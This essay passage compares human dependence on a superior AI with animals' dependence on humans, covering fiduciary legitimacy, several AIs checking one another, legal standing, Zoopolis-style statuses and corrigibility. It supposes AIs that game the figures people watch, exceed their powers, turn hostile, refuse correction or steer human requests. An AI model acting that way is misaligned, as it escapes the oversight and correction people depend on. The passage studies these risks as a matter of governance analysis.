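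The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against government by guardians who supposedly know best, because he thought no group of people could have the knowledge and virtue the job demands. Rost points out that a superior AI might well have the knowledge, so critics of rule by AI would need other arguments. One is the philosopher David Estlund's argument that expertise doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule.

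Fiduciary theory looks more promising because a fiduciary's authority can be legitimate even if the people it serves didn't choose it. A child doesn't choose her guardian, and the legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent argues that a state's authority likewise rests on a duty to serve its people. Humans who never voted for a superior AI might still accept it on those terms. But Rost notes that fiduciary power has to be revocable and that the beneficiaries have to be able to judge the fiduciary's performance. A court is supposed to judge this for a ward who can't, but no court could take away a superior AI's powers.

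People might instead judge the AI by its results, as patients do with surgeons. Rost thinks this is the best route to legitimate authority for an AI, but it becomes harder as the gap in ability widens. Suppose an AI runs the hospitals and life expectancy rises by three years. To credit the AI, people would need to know what would have happened without it, and only the AI might be able to work that out. It might also have chosen to improve the figures people watch. Rost suggests restricting an AI to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

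The AI's role might not stay limited. A legislature that saw the AI doing well could give it one more responsibility every few years. Each vote might be sensible, yet human governments could end up with very little to do without anyone breaking a law. The AI might also exceed its powers in a pandemic, save many lives and get permission afterwards.

### Several keepers

A dog whose owner gives it up may find another owner, and a child whose father drinks may have a careful mother. Similarly, if there were several superior AIs, one might protect people when another failed to. Rost believes any workable arrangement would probably need AIs that check one another, but analyses only a single AI.

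Suppose there are three AIs, each with a 1% chance of turning against people in any year. Suppose also that a single loyal AI can restrain the others and make them loyal again before the next year begins.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk | Chance that care lasts a century |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 1% | 37% |
| Three AIs, and one loyal AI is enough to protect people | 0.0001% | 99.99% |
| The same three, with a 0.1% yearly chance of a fault that turns them all | 0.1% | 90% |
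| Three AIs, and one hostile AI is enough to destroy people | 3% | 5% |

In the third arrangement, a shared fault accounts for nearly all the risk, even though it is only a tenth as likely as a fault in any one AI. Shared faults are a serious possibility because companies train their AIs by similar methods on much of the same text.

In the last arrangement, having more keepers makes things worse. Migrating birds are already in that position, since a species that is safe in the country where it breeds may be hunted in the country where it winters. Whether humans would be too depends on whether an AI could protect them more easily than it could kill them. There is reason to worry that killing would be easier, since a single engineered plague might be enough.

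The keepers also need a motive to restrain one another. Europe had thousands of egg farmers in the 1990s, but their number didn't protect the hens, because the farmers competed on price and had no reason to police each other's cages. The European Union banned the barest cages from 2012. Competition could likewise lead AIs to treat humans worse, unless the AIs were built to protect humans or had agreed to do so.

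Some AIs might accept restraint because it would make others trust them. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that English kings could borrow more after the revolution of 1688 because Parliament could now stop them from defaulting. An AI that let its rivals hold it to its promises might get better deals in the same way. But the promises would mostly be to other AIs, and humans would benefit only if somebody had a reason to include them.

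### A right to go to court

A child can sue through an adult who acts for her, but in most countries an animal can't sue at all. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled, five to two, that an elephant called Happy had no right to challenge her confinement in the Bronx Zoo, because the legal remedy her lawyers had chosen was only for humans. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, had ruled the other way for a chimpanzee called Cecilia, who then moved from a zoo to a sanctuary in Brazil. Under a 2014 New Zealand law, a forest called Te Urewera owns itself, and a board acts on its behalf.

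Legal standing of this kind lets a dependant, or someone who speaks for it, start a case without waiting for the authorities to act. Hamilton explains that Pettit once used the word *antipower* for the ability of weaker people to hold the powerful to account. Standing gives a child some antipower because a court can enforce its decision against her parents. Standing would work against a superior AI only if the AI chose to obey the court.

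Legal standing might still be useful for correcting the mistakes of an AI that cared about people, though it couldn't restrain one that had stopped caring. A well-meaning AI with a great deal else to do might decide to flood a valley because it had overlooked a village. If the villagers could bring a case, and the AI would obey a ruling against it, they might save their homes.

### Citizens, nations and neighbours

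In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and the philosopher Will Kymlicka argue that animals should have rights and a place in politics. They think that every animal has a right not to be harmed or killed for human benefit, and that people's other duties to an animal depend on how its life is connected with theirs.

| Animals | Status | What it would give them | What it might give humans under AI |
|---|---|---|---|
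| Domesticated, such as dogs and cows | Citizenship | Full membership of a society shared with people | Full membership of a society shared with AIs |
| Wild, such as wolves | Sovereignty | Territory that people may not take over | Territory that AIs may not take over |
| Living near people but apart from them, such as crows and raccoons | Denizenship, a right of residence | Safety where they live, without full membership | Safety in places that AIs run |

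Citizenship would make a pet more secure. In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) compare domesticated animals with children, who have a right to health care whoever is looking after them. If a child's carers fail, the state has to step in. A dog with the same status wouldn't lose its medical care if its owner lost their job. For humans, citizenship might mean a guaranteed share of the medicine and wealth that AIs produced.

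Citizens also have a say in how their society works. In *Political Animals*, an online debate about their later work, Donaldson and Kymlicka describe sanctuaries for former farm animals where people watch how the animals use the place and adapt it, for example by enlarging a pond. In *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, the political theorist Rainer Bauböck accepts that this can work on a small scale. But national governments make the laws that sanctuaries have to follow, and animals can't take much part in national politics. Humans might similarly have a say in local matters while AIs set the rules that local decisions had to follow.

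An AI might say that humans weren't capable of more. People have often said this of animals, and *Unruly Beasts* (Donaldson and Kymlicka, 2014) disputes it. Citizenship also brings obligations. *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (Kymlicka and Donaldson, 2014) discusses the worry that citizenship would give people another reason to make animals behave in ways that suit humans. An AI that provided free health care to its human citizens might also expect them to give up smoking and climbing.

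*Sovereignty* would leave humans with far more autonomy. Donaldson and Kymlicka see it as protection against conquest, colonization and foreign rule, and say that a community doesn't have to earn it by governing well. They note that some countries have murder rates almost 100 times higher than others, but nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make it safer. By the same reasoning, human crime and folly wouldn't entitle an AI to take charge. It could help with a disaster that humans couldn't handle, such as a plague. But Donaldson and Kymlicka think it is wrong to make others dependent, or to treat them as dependent where they can manage for themselves.

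This would require the keeper to give up a lot. Donaldson and Kymlicka want people to stop extending roads, mines and settlements into wild habitats, and to stop polluting them from outside. An AI that accepted the same terms would have to keep its industry, and the heat from it, out of human territory. A great deal would also depend on how much territory humans had when the border was drawn.

Under *denizenship*, each side owes the other less. Donaldson and Kymlicka say their city shouldn't be free to build a highway that cuts its wild residents off from food or water, but that people may scare coyotes away from their homes. Human denizens could stay in cities that AIs had rebuilt for their own purposes, and the AIs would have to leave them safe routes through. Bauböck thinks denizenship suits crows and coyotes, but he points out that democracies have come to see it as a problem when people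 have no part in choosing the government they live under and no route to citizenship.

### Status that the stronger party can withdraw

All these statuses depend on the stronger party's restraint. Bauböck says that a treaty to protect wild animals would really be a treaty between human states, and humans would check that other humans kept it. He thinks animals will do better only if most voters decide that they should. *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy* also stresses that members of a mixed community have to feel enough solidarity to make sacrifices for one another.

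A government can easily withdraw its human citizens' status. In GLOBALCIT's *Political Animals*, Paola Cavalieri recalls that governments stripped millions of people of their nationality in the last century, leaving them with no institution to claim their rights. At least four and a half million people are stateless today.

Donaldson and Kymlicka admit that their proposal may look utopian. They find it ironic that skeptics who deny that animals can take part in peaceful politics often end up arguing that humans can't restrain themselves. Donaldson and Kymlicka believe that humans can, and they have some evidence, such as the Endangered Species Act. There is no comparable evidence about superior AI.

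A formal status might still be better than an unwritten habit of kindness. If an AI had announced a border, everyone would notice when it built something on the wrong side, including any other AI that had promised to defend the border. The Supreme Court's ruling for the Cherokees didn't save their land, but it established that Georgia was in the wrong, and a powerful ally might have acted on that ruling.

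### Goals that do not change

If nothing outside a superior AI could restrain it, people would have to rely on its goals. Legislators sometimes try to fix a keeper's goals in advance. Since 1894, New York's constitution has required the state to keep its forest preserve in the Adirondack and Catskill mountains "forever" wild. Changing this takes votes in two successive legislatures and a referendum. Voters have approved exceptions for a motorway and some ski runs, but most of the forest is still there. The rule has lasted because it is hard to change and each generation of New Yorkers has, on the whole, not wanted to change it.

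An AI might stick to its goals much more firmly than that, which would be good only if they were the right goals. In 1928 John B. Watson, one of the leading psychologists of his day, published a popular guide to bringing up children. He told parents not to hug their children or let them sit on their laps, and to shake hands with them in the morning. He presumably meant well, but later research found that young children need affection. If someone had built an AI nursemaid in 1928 and permanently fixed its idea of a child's interests to match Watson's, it would still refuse to hug children today. Sparrow has the same worry about locking in an AI's motives.

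The formula for care that can end and return allows a rough comparison of fixed and changeable goals. Suppose changeable goals have a 1% chance of going wrong each year and, once wrong, a 10% chance of being corrected each year. They would then be right about 91% of the time. Fixed goals stay right or wrong forever, so people should expect more good years from fixing goals only if they are more than 91% sure that the goals are right. If nobody could correct changeable goals, they would almost certainly go wrong eventually, and over a long enough period it would be better to fix goals that had only a 50% chance of being right.

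This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some would be much worse than others. A fixed goal that gave slightly too much weight to safety might be a permanent nuisance, while one based only on human smiles could be worse than extinction. Even so, the comparison shows why it matters so much whether people could still correct a superior AI.

AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down, even though it has reasons to resist. Rost sees few ways for a superior AI to be corrigible. It might value being correctable, or its design might make escape impossible however clever it became. It might also work out for itself that accepting correction would earn people's trust and help it govern. Nobody has shown how to achieve any of these in a superior AI, which would be powerful enough to refuse correction.

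An AI whose one fixed goal was to remain correctable could leave most of its other goals open. It wouldn't need a complete account of human interests, because it would keep asking people and changing course when they objected. This goal seems better to make permanent than any list of what is good for humans. But a small group might gain control of how the AI is corrected and use the AI against everyone else. The AI might also influence what people asked for, perhaps without intending to.

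Another option is to make commitments temporary. *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organization Forethought, lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open, and Rost's limited AI would need regular renewal. For example, an AI might agree not to edit human embryos for 30 years, after which the people born in that time could decide whether to keep the rule. This would work only if the AI still considered itself bound by their decision after the 30 years ended.
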